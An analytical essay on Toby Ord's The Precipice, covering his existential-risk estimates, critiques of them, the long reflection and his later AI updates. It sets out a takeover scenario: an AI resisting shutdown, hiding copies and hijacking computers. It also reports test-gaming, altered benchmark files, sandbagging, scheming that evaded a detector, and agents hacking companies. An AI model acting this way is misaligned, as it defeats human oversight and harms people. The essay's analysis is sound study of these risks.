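# Toby Ord's The Precipice on AI as the largest existential risk and on reaching existential security

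## The 2020 estimates: one in ten for unaligned AI, one in six in total

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential catastrophes, which would end humanity's future or permanently spoil it. Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, first worked on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find ways of doing the most good. The book is best known for two estimates of risk over the next hundred years. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from human values in ways that matter, at one in ten. He rates every other danger in the book as far less likely to cause such a catastrophe. Yet he also writes that AI could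 help protect humanity from those other dangers, which raises the question of whether aligned AI, which lacks this mismatch with human values, might bring humanity to safety.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such a catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest case, but an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would also count. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book, Ord described humanity's potential as the value of the best futures that people could realistically still bring about. An existential catastrophe shrinks the range of possible futures to a few poor ones. A dark age that ends after a thousand years therefore does not qualify, however many people die in it, but a regime that people would not have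 chosen and can never remove may well, even if eight billion people go on living under it.

"The precipice" is Ord's name for the period, begun by the atomic bomb, in which humanity can destroy itself and has not yet secured itself against doing so. Before the bomb, the main threats came from nature, and *Homo sapiens* has survived those for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been even 1 percent a century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so the true figure must be much lower. Ord put it at around one in 10,000 a century in the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). There is no such record for the dangers that people create. Industry is a couple of centuries old, nuclear weapons are less than one century old, and AI that beats people at everything did not yet exist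 when Ord was writing.

### The table and its caveats

Ord gives his estimate for each risk in a table. Michael Aird (2020), then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, copied most of the entries into a public database of existential risk estimates. These are the main estimates.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
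| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The "other" row is a mixed bag: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments.

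Ord asks readers not to treat these figures as objective or precise. They are his best guesses, based partly on knowledge he did not fit into the chapters, and are meant to show the right order of magnitude. Each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher ...". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird's first reaction was surprise that the range was so narrow. The caveat mostly repeats the claim about orders of magnitude, since the halfway point between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 3.2. But Aird doubts that anyone can know even the order of magnitude here, however many years they spend thinking about it. The AI estimate could easily be a hundred times too high, though not a hundred times too low, since it is already one in ten.

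### Where one in ten comes from

Ord's one in ten for AI is the product of two probabilities. The first is the chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task arrives within the century, which Ord puts at about one in two and presents as the overall view of experts in the field. The second is the chance that humanity loses its potential if such AI does arrive. When he explains the one in ten in the book, Ord gives no number for this second probability and writes only that nobody should be shocked if agents that outperform people across the board were to inherit the future. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he put the chance that humanity "manages to survive that transition" in charge of its future at 80 percent, which leaves a one in five chance that it doesn't.

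1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

Some data supports the first factor. The book's pages on AI, which the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, rely on a 2016 survey of more than 300 leading machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10 percent chance that it could by 2025. The answers depended heavily on the wording, as Ord says in a note. Respondents who were asked about occupations instead of tasks put the 50 percent date at 2138. The estimate of one in two within the century falls between what the two versions imply, so it is a fair reading of the survey, though the survey itself is shaky.

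The second factor depends much more on Ord's own judgment. Half of the researchers in the same survey put the chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" at 5 percent or more. Using 5 percent instead of Ord's 20 would lower the product from 10 percent to 2.5. Ord follows the experts on the technology's arrival, but his estimate of the risk that follows is about four times the median expert's. The comparison is rough because people may interpret "extremely bad" and "existential catastrophe" differently. Ord's reason is that the people working on alignment find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, so he thinks it is hard to be more than 80 percent confident of success.

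People disagree about how to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. A common approach is to start with a tiny probability and raise it only when hard evidence comes in. Ord instead starts from an overall impression and adjusts it to fit the evidence. The two approaches give similar answers when there is plenty of evidence, but here there is little, so the estimate depends mostly on the starting point. Ord told the interviewers that he saw no reason to start out nearly certain that people will stay in control once something smarter exists, and that anything from 5 to 95 percent seemed to him a reasonable starting point. That is defensible, but it means that one in ten is mostly a prior, and Ord concedes that a little new evidence could move big, uncertain figures like this one the most.

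Ord also disagrees with the argument that the risk is lower because nobody would build something so plainly dangerous. He thinks people are less cautious than this assumes. States built nuclear arsenals knowing what they could do, and some strategists counted mutual destruction as an advantage. He adds that the evidence on AI will probably stay unclear, so that some developers put the risk at 50 percent and others at 2 percent, and the second group will go ahead.

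### The takeover scenario

The one-in-five estimate rests on a particular scenario, and Ord calls the case for it the most speculative case for any major risk in the book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), had worked out its main steps years earlier.

Ord's version, reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, begins with reinforcement learning, the technique behind many game-playing systems. An agent receives reward for certain acts and outcomes, and with practice becomes very good at achieving them. Designers can write the reward function, the rule that determines what earns reward, by hand, or the system can infer it by watching an expert. Ord thinks neither method can yet capture human values, because they are too complex to write down and nobody knows how to infer them fully from behaviour.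 People also disagree and change their minds. Any near-term attempt would produce a flawed copy with something important missing, and the missing part matters more as the system becomes more capable. Ord regards even this as something of a best case, because it assumes that the builders are trying to capture human values, and some will care more about profit or winning wars.

A flawed system is dangerous because it would resist correction, even without fear or spite. A system that maximises reward gets less of it if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. It would resist repair for the same reason, since a better-aligned replacement would lead to less reward as measured by its present reward function. Extra money, computing power and human helpers would be useful whatever its final goal. People would predictably interfere with all of this, so the system has a reason to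 hide its efforts until they can no longer put up much resistance.

Some sceptics find it incoherent that a machine could be clever enough to seize the world yet fail to notice that this isn't what anybody meant. Ord answers that it would notice, but researchers don't yet know how to build a system that would then change its goals to fit ours instead of working around us.

Ord gives one easy-to-follow example of how an AI system could take over, as a lower bound on what is possible. The system gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself. It takes over millions of badly secured computers and uses them to steal money, then recruits people with the money, blackmail and propaganda. Human criminals had already done each of these things. The last step, from criminal power to world power, is more speculative, and Ord lists several routes, including self-improvement, new weapons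 and the manipulation of national leaders. The system would not need robots, since Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won control of large parts of the world by getting other people to do the fighting.

Ord's one in ten is the chance that unaligned AI causes humanity to permanently lose control over its future. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI to be an extinction risk, since even an AI that had gone badly wrong might keep people around, possibly as the most interesting thing within its reach. People who quote the one in ten as the chance that AI kills everyone therefore misstate his claim.

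It is less clear what else the figure covers. Ord mentions people gradually handing more power to AI systems, as well as the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones, but Aird could not tell whether the one in ten includes these. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* distinguishes systems that don't try to follow their operators from four other sources of risk: systems that try to but make catastrophic mistakes, systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator, systems that deliver what humanity believes it values but not what it would value on reflection, and systems that do harm as a side effect, for example by destabilizing nuclear strategy. If Ord's number covers only the first kind of system and the other risks are not negligible, his view implies a total risk from AI above one in ten. Ord focuses on the first kind, and his table has only one row for AI.

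In 2020, Ord drew a fairly mild conclusion from this. He saw the possibility of an existential risk from AI as a reason to proceed "with due caution" but not to abandon the technology, which might lead to solutions to other major risks or reveal ones that people would have missed.

### Adding up to one in six

The total follows closely from the rows. Treat the risks as independent, and the chance of coming through the century is the product of the chances of coming through each one. The natural risks are too small to show up, which leaves seven entries:

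0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.822

That makes the risk about 17.8 percent. An exact one in six would be 16.7 percent, and rounding easily explains the difference. Without AI, the remaining risks come to about 8.7 percent, so AI accounts for roughly half of Ord's total, and uncertainty about AI makes the total uncertain too. Changing only the AI estimate by Ord's own factor of 3, down or up, gives a total of about 12 percent or about 36 percent.

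Treating the risks as independent is a simplification. Ord thinks some conditions raise several risks at once, and told Wiblin and colleagues that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century, mostly by making other dangers worse. When risks are positively correlated, the true total is somewhat lower than a calculation assuming independence would give, because the same unlucky futures count toward more than one risk. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about AI.

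A larger qualification is that Ord's estimates already allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. He writes that they would have been substantially higher under business as usual. He gives no number for that case, but compares it to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers would mean a risk of one in three. University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, an alumni interview with Ord, mentions that the astronomer Martin Rees had used the odds of Russian roulette in a 2003 book. Ord hopes humanity will do better than the one-in-six forecast and reach existential security, a state where the risk is low and stays low.

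### Are the figures far too high?

In 2020, James Fodor published a critical review of *The Precipice* that focused on its two largest named risks. Aird's entry in the database lists Fodor's estimates as 0.05 percent for unaligned AI and 0.0002 percent for engineered pandemics. The first is 200 times lower than Ord's figure and the second more than 10,000 times lower. Fodor warns readers not to take these numbers very seriously either. He wanted to lay out the steps behind an estimate, which Ord had not done.

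Fodor accepts the one in two chance that AI arrives. Three more things then have to happen, and Fodor gives each a one in ten chance if the previous ones have happened: the AI gains the power to displace humanity, it has a reason to do so, and its dominance lasts.

1/2 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/2,000

Fodor argues that people do not gain power through intelligence. Hitler and Stalin were not the most intelligent people of their generation. They captured existing institutions and inspired loyalty and fear, which a program without a body would struggle to do. Fodor also objects that Ord's whole argument assumes an AI that maximises reward. People often settle for good enough or act out of habit, and an AI might be built similarly, perhaps even by copying a human brain. Finally, Fodor sees no reason why an AI's values should stay fixed for ever when human values have not.

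The point about motive is the best of these. Ord presents reinforcement learning as one leading route to general AI among others, but then reasons as though it were the only one. The point about power is weaker, because persuasion requires words rather than a body, and an AI might also have any other talent that brings power. Fodor's further objection, that deep learning is task-specific and depends on a clear score, is outdated now that language models do many kinds of work that have no clear score.

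Permanence looks like the weakest of the three. An AI misaligned enough to subjugate people might later change its values in their favour, but there is little reason to expect it. Setting that factor near 1 raises Fodor's estimate tenfold, to about 0.5 percent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who answered Fodor's review, went further. Shah put the chance of arrival at 80 percent and the chance that many AI systems together would have both the motive and the means to take power at one in ten. That comes to about 8 percent, close to Ord's figure. The two chains of probabilities have much the same structure. Almost all of the difference comes from a few conditional probabilities that nobody can measure, and multiplying several one-in-ten chances quickly produces a very small number.

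For pandemics, Fodor multiplies the probabilities of five steps: that a pathogen able to kill everyone is possible at all (1 percent), that people learn to make it this century (10 percent), that someone makes and releases it (20 percent), and that public health measures and then medicine both fail (10 percent each). The first step lowers the estimate most. Even Ebola at its worst kills about 90 percent of the people it infects, whereas extinction would require killing more than 99.9999 percent of the world's population. As Aird notes, though, Fodor is estimating the risk of extinction, while Ord is estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which also includes a collapse without recovery. This difference explains some of the enormous gap between their estimates.

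In the book, Ord replies to more sceptical readers, such as someone who puts the AI risk at one in a hundred. He writes that it doesn't take much evidence to move a person from there to one in ten, and that a risk of either size would be a key global priority. He said much the same to Wiblin and colleagues about 2 percent, which he called "just not all that different". He is right about one in a hundred, since evidence eleven times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would close the gap. Starting from Fodor's one in 2,000, the evidence would have to be more than 200 times more likely, so the disagreement there is real. But one in 2,000 is still five times Ord's estimate for all natural risks combined, so his reply still works as a case for taking AI seriously.

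It gives less support to the idea of the precipice, which depends on the total risk being too high to sustain for long. At one in six a century, humanity has an even chance of lasting a little under four centuries. Ord accepts that at 1 percent the period could go on for a very long time. Changing only his AI figure to one in a hundred still leaves a total of 9.6 percent, which gives an even chance of lasting about seven centuries. Using both of Fodor's figures lowers the total to 5.6 percent and extends this to about twelve centuries. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which Fodor did not examine and whose size surprised Aird.

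## The 2020 strategy: existential security, then a long reflection

Ord does not expect the precipice to last more than a few centuries, because either people bring the risk down or an existential catastrophe eventually happens. His book therefore sets out what he calls a grand strategy for humanity, with three phases: reach existential security, hold a long reflection on which future would be best, and then set about achieving humanity's potential. In a 2019 talk previewing the book, Ord said that it wouldn't hurt to start reflecting now, but that getting to safety is more urgent.

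The first phase, reaching existential security, has two parts. Preserving humanity's potential means dealing with the dangers of the next few decades, such as unaligned AI and engineered pandemics, along with conditions that make them worse. Protecting it means building norms and institutions that keep later dangers small. Ord compares the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. People can work on both at once. They don't have to foresee every future risk, as long as humanity takes each new one seriously from the start.

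That would be a big change, because people mostly learn to manage risks by trial and error. After something goes wrong, they work out why, and the memory of it creates the political will for reform. Humanity would get no second try after an existential catastrophe. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that governments also neglect most of the people their decisions affect, because those people have not been born yet. He suggested giving them representatives, perhaps with reserved seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. He is much warier of a world government, which could turn into global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. In the book, he guesses that security needs only the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from ruining everyone's future.

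### Why low risk has to stay low

Suppose the existential risk in successive centuries is r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The chance of surviving the first n centuries is then

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) … (1 − rₙ)

If the risk stays at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent. A lower constant risk only delays existential catastrophe. In Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), a podcast interview, Ord pointed out that even 1 percent a century would give humanity only about 100 more centuries on average. That is a twentieth of the time *Homo sapiens* has already survived.

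Now suppose the risk starts at one in six but halves every century:

(1 − 1/6)(1 − 1/12)(1 − 1/24) … ≈ 0.70

Humanity then has about a 70 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however many centuries pass. The first century accounts for more than half of the remaining 30 percent. Ord's own example in the book starts with a 1 percent risk that falls by a tenth each century, which makes the chance of never suffering a catastrophe just over 90 percent.

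Humanity has a nonzero chance of surviving forever if and only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite sum and no single century brings certain doom. It therefore isn't enough for the risk to keep falling. If it fell from one in six to one in seven, then one in eight, and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries would be 5/(n + 5), which is a third after ten centuries, under 5 percent after a hundred, and approaches zero as n grows.

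The total risk over all centuries also has to be small. In the 2019 talk, Ord suggested that humanity could get the risk down to something like one in a million per century and then lower it by a very small percentage each century. With a decline of 1 percent a century, the total risk over all time would be about one in 10,000. If the same decline started from one in six, humanity's chance of survival would be less than one in 30 million. The slow decline works only after a steep drop, so Ord's strategy needs both parts of the first phase.

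Aird adds that risk could also settle at a constant level, provided the level is extremely low and the future has an end. If humanity had a trillion years before some external limit, such as the death of the last stars, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 percent. That annual risk equals one in a trillion per century, a hundred million times lower than Ord's estimate of the natural risk. Reaching that level would eventually require dealing with asteroids and supervolcanoes as well.

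### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high level of existential risk makes reducing it more important only if the risk will soon fall. Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, starts from a simple model that Ord had developed with Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of a catastrophe that ends all value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

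If someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v/r, the value of this century plus the expected value of all that follows.

fr × v/r = fv

The r cancels out, so halving this century's risk from 20 percent to 10 is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 percent to 1, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to cut but a shorter expected future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century. Under the more generous assumption that an action cuts the risk by a tenth in every century, it is still worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20 percent.

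A "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's name for a dangerous period that gives way to a safe one, does change the result. The table shows the value Thorstad found, in centuries of human existence, for a one-tenth cut in this century's risk if the risk stays at 20 percent throughout the dangerous period and then drops.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
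|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low, and Ord's plan aims at both. If the risk starts at one in six and halves each century, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 140,000 centuries. Ord can therefore accept the mathematics, but he needs to give a reason to expect risk to fall, and Thorstad doubts that there is a good one. If new technology makes the present so dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future worse.

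Ord's main answer is that humanity can become wiser. He writes in the book's introduction that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight that its new power requires. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he compared humanity to an adolescent, strong enough to get into serious trouble but too impatient to think about the rest of its life. He thought humanity could become wiser partly through institutions that help countries act in their common interest. He advised against trying to slow technology down, because other countries would move ahead of any that held back, and the few people who worried about the long term would only annoy the people they needed to persuade.

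He gives two further reasons. Some work, such as building good institutions or understanding the risks better, lowers the risk in many centuries at once, so a constant effort could steadily lower the risk over time. There may also eventually be no more dangerous technologies to invent, if technology reaches a limit.

Thorstad finds that the appeal to wisdom lacks detail. One virtue Ord hopes humanity will acquire is unity, but a large country already contains a good share of the world's people, so merging it into a single world actor would multiply the population it cares about by twenty at most. Existential risk would then matter up to twenty times more to it, while the argument needs risk to fall by a far larger factor. Patience, another virtue, has a different problem, because voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

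The calculation about unity ignores competition between countries, which take risks with technology partly because they fear that others will get there first. A united humanity would have no such fear. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the problem wouldn't be that hard if this were "a single player game". Unity would therefore help, but Ord's own claim that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all" is a reason to doubt that humanity will unite.

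Thorstad thinks the best argument for a coming fall in existential risk is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, when the biggest dangers on Ord's list come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it, and Ord himself is wary of developing one. And each country would prefer that others pay for global safety. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils.

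The risk may still fall, and the case for reducing it may hold even if a fall is unlikely. With a billion years ahead, even a one in a thousand chance that risk follows the halving schedule makes the one-tenth cut worth about 140 centuries. In a forum discussion of the paper, Thorstad granted that on many assumptions a one in a million chance of a strong enough fall still gives reducing risk astronomical value. The introduction to a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, claims only that reducing risk may be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so".

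Thorstad's argument seriously weakens the line of thought in *The Precipice* that moves Ord most, that existential risk matters more than almost anything else because of the size of the future. Ord also appeals to the people alive when a catastrophe strikes and to what people owe earlier generations. On those grounds, a one in six chance of disaster within a century is a strong reason to act, whatever happens to the risk afterwards.

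### What the long reflection is for

Ord thinks that once humanity is safe and no longer has to hurry, it should take the time to work out what it wants. He argues that moral philosophers have mostly studied wrong actions and bad outcomes, and have paid much less attention to which of several wonderful futures would be best. Philosophers would have a central role in the long reflection, but it would also need scientists, engineers, economists and political theorists to work out which futures are possible and how to reach them.

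Some of the questions are very practical. Ord's examples in the interview with Fitch include how to govern a growing number of planets, and whether people should all keep certain qualities in common or be free to change their bodies in different directions. If civilisation splits into many societies, they may need a constitution that keeps them from destroying each other. Ord allows that it might be best to settle millions of worlds and let each decide for itself, instead of choosing one plan for everybody.

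He told Fitch that the long reflection could last for centuries. It would be a public conversation open to anyone, though many people would be busy with other things. The book's restriction applies to bold, potentially irreversible actions that could fix much of humanity's future course, such as genetically improving human biology. Before taking such a step, people should be confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming for.

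William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, had already described a much larger version of the long reflection. *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, a critical forum post, quotes his description of perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years and waiting to settle the stars until they finish. Critics often treat the two versions as one, though some of their objections apply much better to MacAskill's.

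### Could anyone hold one?

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that a long reflection would require a world government. He considers irreversible change normal, because many people's small choices push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes so broad and deep that they would be enormously expensive to undo. Preventing such drift for centuries would mean controlling ordinary life everywhere, whereas preventing a nuclear war means stopping a few exceptional events. Hanson also thinks the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion would come to see it as proper, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block that forever. A reflection that people could never leave might itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

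Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) had raised similar doubts a year earlier. Stocker asks whether humanity could eliminate existential risk without first making momentous, irreversible decisions. He expects that sustaining the reflection would require authoritarian institutions, because many people would have to give up short-term gains. He also doubts that philosophers can solve ethics in isolation or that there is a single best future to find. Finally, he wonders why people who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project would ever want to stop.

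Ord's version of the long reflection avoids some of these criticisms. People would carry on with their own projects, so they wouldn't be cut off from ordinary life. The reflection may end in favour of many different societies, so it doesn't depend on there being one best future. Its rule about bold, irreversible steps doesn't require freezing the rest of society.

Hanson's point about drift is harder to answer. If parents made small genetic changes to their children for two centuries, no single choice would be bold or irreversible, but together the changes could remake the species. Stopping them would take the kind of control that Hanson describes and Ord wants to avoid. If nobody stopped them, people would settle one of Ord's own questions without much reflection. Ord's modest version is feasible largely because it doesn't try to stop gradual changes like these, so it protects less of the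 future than the phrase "long reflection" suggests.

Stocker's first question also raises a problem for the order of the phases. Rules strict enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous pathogen might need worldwide surveillance, which might be very hard to remove later. The EA Forum reference article *Long reflection* mentions the argument that reducing risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that treating them as separate stages makes no sense. Ord's preference for minimal international rules shows that he sees the danger, but it doesn't remove the conflict. People will have to make some choices about what kind of world to live in before they have had centuries to think about them.

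*The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises a different objection, that a pause in growth could make people worse at thinking. Commerce and engineering reward those who understand how the world works. Without growth, people can gain only at each other's expense, and moral argument becomes a way to claim a larger share. The post recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people settle space. It notes that a ban on growth is only one reading of MacAskill's proposal, and the objection about growth has little force against Ord's version, which lets most activity continue. But if people settle space during the reflection, it might be impossible to call them back.

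Some defenders accept that a long reflection could go badly but argue that the alternatives are worse. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, one commenter would rather risk an endless reflection than have AI destroy humanity or economic pressure reshape human values beyond recognition. The commenter adds that most human societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly, so people may tolerate a static world better than Hanson expects. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replies that he would prefer an unrestrained future of emulated human minds to an eternal reflection, and that such a future would contain a great deal of value. Another commenter thinks the debate may come too late, because people will probably have to decide what to do about AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) long before a reflection lasting centuries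 could reach conclusions.

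## The 2024 update: what had changed, and why Ord gave no new figures

*The Precipice* describes the risks as they stood around 2019. In February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the biggest in a talk called *The Precipice Revisited*, which he published that July. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed.

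On climate, much of the existential risk comes from extreme warming, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. When a reader pointed out that the panel had also come to expect serious harm at lower temperatures, Ord replied that "mixed" might be a better verdict on climate too. On nuclear war, he had kept the book's estimate low partly because nobody knew how the existing arsenals could cause extinction. He now expected the arsenals to grow, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in 2026. On pandemics, scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten, but AI was making it easier for people with little training to engineer a pathogen.

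Ord gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed that much. The rounding hardly matters for climate change, since doubling a risk of one in 1,000 adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the total. Doubling the AI risk would raise the total from about 18 percent to about 27, an increase larger than all the other risks in the book combined. But 20 percent still rounds to one in ten, so the AI risk could have doubled without changing the published figure. In 2025, Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was "not sure" whether the AI figure had drifted up or down.

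### From game players to language models

The leading AI systems of 2019 played games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it kept trying to win whatever its opponent did to stop it. The book's takeover scenario involves a similar system acting in the real world. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. Ord pointed out that these are not inherently agents, although people can build agents out of them, so the book's scenario no longer applied directly.

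Language models also contain a lot of information about human values. A game-playing system may treat shooting an enemy no differently from taking a knight in chess. A language model was trained on about a trillion words, including many stories in which people judge how others treat each other. Ord concluded that developers no longer had to worry about giving AI enough information about ethics, but they still had to make it care about ethics.

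This is good news, but not as good as it might seem, because the dangerous AI in the book also understood that it wasn't doing what people wanted.

Ord also expected language models to improve quickly towards human ability, and thought they might then level off unless developers found a new approach. People wrote the text that these models learn from, so a model that predicts it perfectly will write like a person, not like something cleverer. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had predicted that AI would pass straight through the human range, because nothing about that range is special to a machine. Ord accepted that models could exceed people at some tasks. For example, some models can describe any topic, without preparation, in 26 words whose initials run from A to Z, which no person could do. His argument isn't conclusive, since predicting the results in a scientific paper can take more skill than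 writing them down.

Developers soon turned to an old method, reinforcement learning. They took models that had already learned from text and trained them further by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Ord told 80,000 Hours that his talk had been "kind of the high water mark" of the hopeful changes, and that some had since reversed. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Within Reason, he said the systems had become "more like agents again", which he found "quite sad".

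He gave several examples. Some models had access to the tests their program had to pass, and wrote a program that did nothing but pass those tests. One company announced that it had used a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek to make some important machine-learning code up to 100 times faster. The gains were not real, and in some cases the model had apparently altered the files used to measure them.

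Ord was more alarmed by scheming, in which a system knows its goal differs from its user's and deceives the user about it. He described tests of OpenAI's o3 by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI. After learning that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a task, the model reasoned that it should do badly, and tried to. He also described an OpenAI experiment in training a model not to scheme. By the end, the model was still scheming, but the detector could no longer find it.

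These were mostly tests, but more serious incidents followed outside them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a trial and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one (Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). These agents had presumably read many statements that breaking into other people's computers is wrong. The incidents fall far short of a takeover, but they are what we would expect if AI knows about human values and doesn't reliably act on them. They also resemble an early step in the book's scenario, where the AI breaks into badly secured computers.

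One piece of luck that has lasted longer is that the most capable models of 2025 did much of their reasoning in plain English, so researchers could often catch them scheming by reading it. Ord called this "an absolute gift" and noted that nobody had planned it for the sake of safety. He thinks most of the changes that have made AI safer were also not made for that purpose. That is a reason not to count on them, because developers were taking the easiest route to better models and could switch as soon as they found an easier one.

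### The test from mathematics

The idea that AI would level off has fared worst in mathematics. In a July interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord discussed AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. He found it impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But he doubted that proving things is the highest mathematical skill. Mathematicians also decide which questions are interesting and occasionally invent new subjects, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, and Ord had not seen AI do that.

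He pointed out that calculators had automated mathematicians' arithmetic and symbolic software had automated their algebra without ending mathematics. Automated proving might likewise push mathematicians towards choosing questions and building theories, though he accepted that AI might eventually take over those jobs too.

Erdős posed his conjecture in 1946, and mathematicians had failed to settle it since, so here AI went beyond the human writing it learned from. This doesn't technically refute Ord's prediction, because he made an exception for new approaches, but the prediction is no longer reassuring, at least for mathematics.

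The disproof fits his more recent view better. In the July interview, he said that the big leaps had come in tasks where a system can check its answers and so practise repeatedly. A computer can check every step of a proof, whereas an AI learning to run a café at a profit would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. The AI also didn't choose the question, which came from Erdős. But a computer can also test programs, and programming is a large part of AI research. An AI also doesn't need to be good at everything to be dangerous. Hacking, for example, is very easy to check because the system can tell whether it got in.

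### Racing and governance

For the first few years after the book, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were the main competitors in the AI race. In 2023 the largest companies in the world joined in. Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to compete with Google's search business, and released a chatbot that threatened some of its users. Google merged its two AI labs and focused them on putting language models into products. Ord thought these companies understood the dangers less well than the labs did. He feared they would push the labs into riskier releases, resist regulation, and make it harder for a lab to stop if it came to believe its systems were too dangerous.

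Later events give little reason to think Ord was too gloomy. In September 2026 the British broadcaster Gaydio relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had turned down pre-release testing of its newest model by Britain's AI Security Institute. One skipped test doesn't prove much, but a company in a race will be tempted to skip voluntary tests. The same month, Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described growing alarm inside the industry after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned. Perrigo also described a struggle to turn the warnings into action.

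Governance was the clearest good news in the 2024 talk. World leaders were now discussing existential risk from AI, which had once been an academic concern. Within 16 months, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, President Biden had signed an executive order on the safety of leading AI systems, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Britain. The US and UK had also each set up an AI safety institute.

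Since then, the British politician Darren Jones has called for a multinational treaty on AI. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Ord had treated the American chip controls, which were meant to delay a Chinese chip industry, as a sign of serious intent. By March 2026 he was warning that they might eventually backfire by pushing China to build one.

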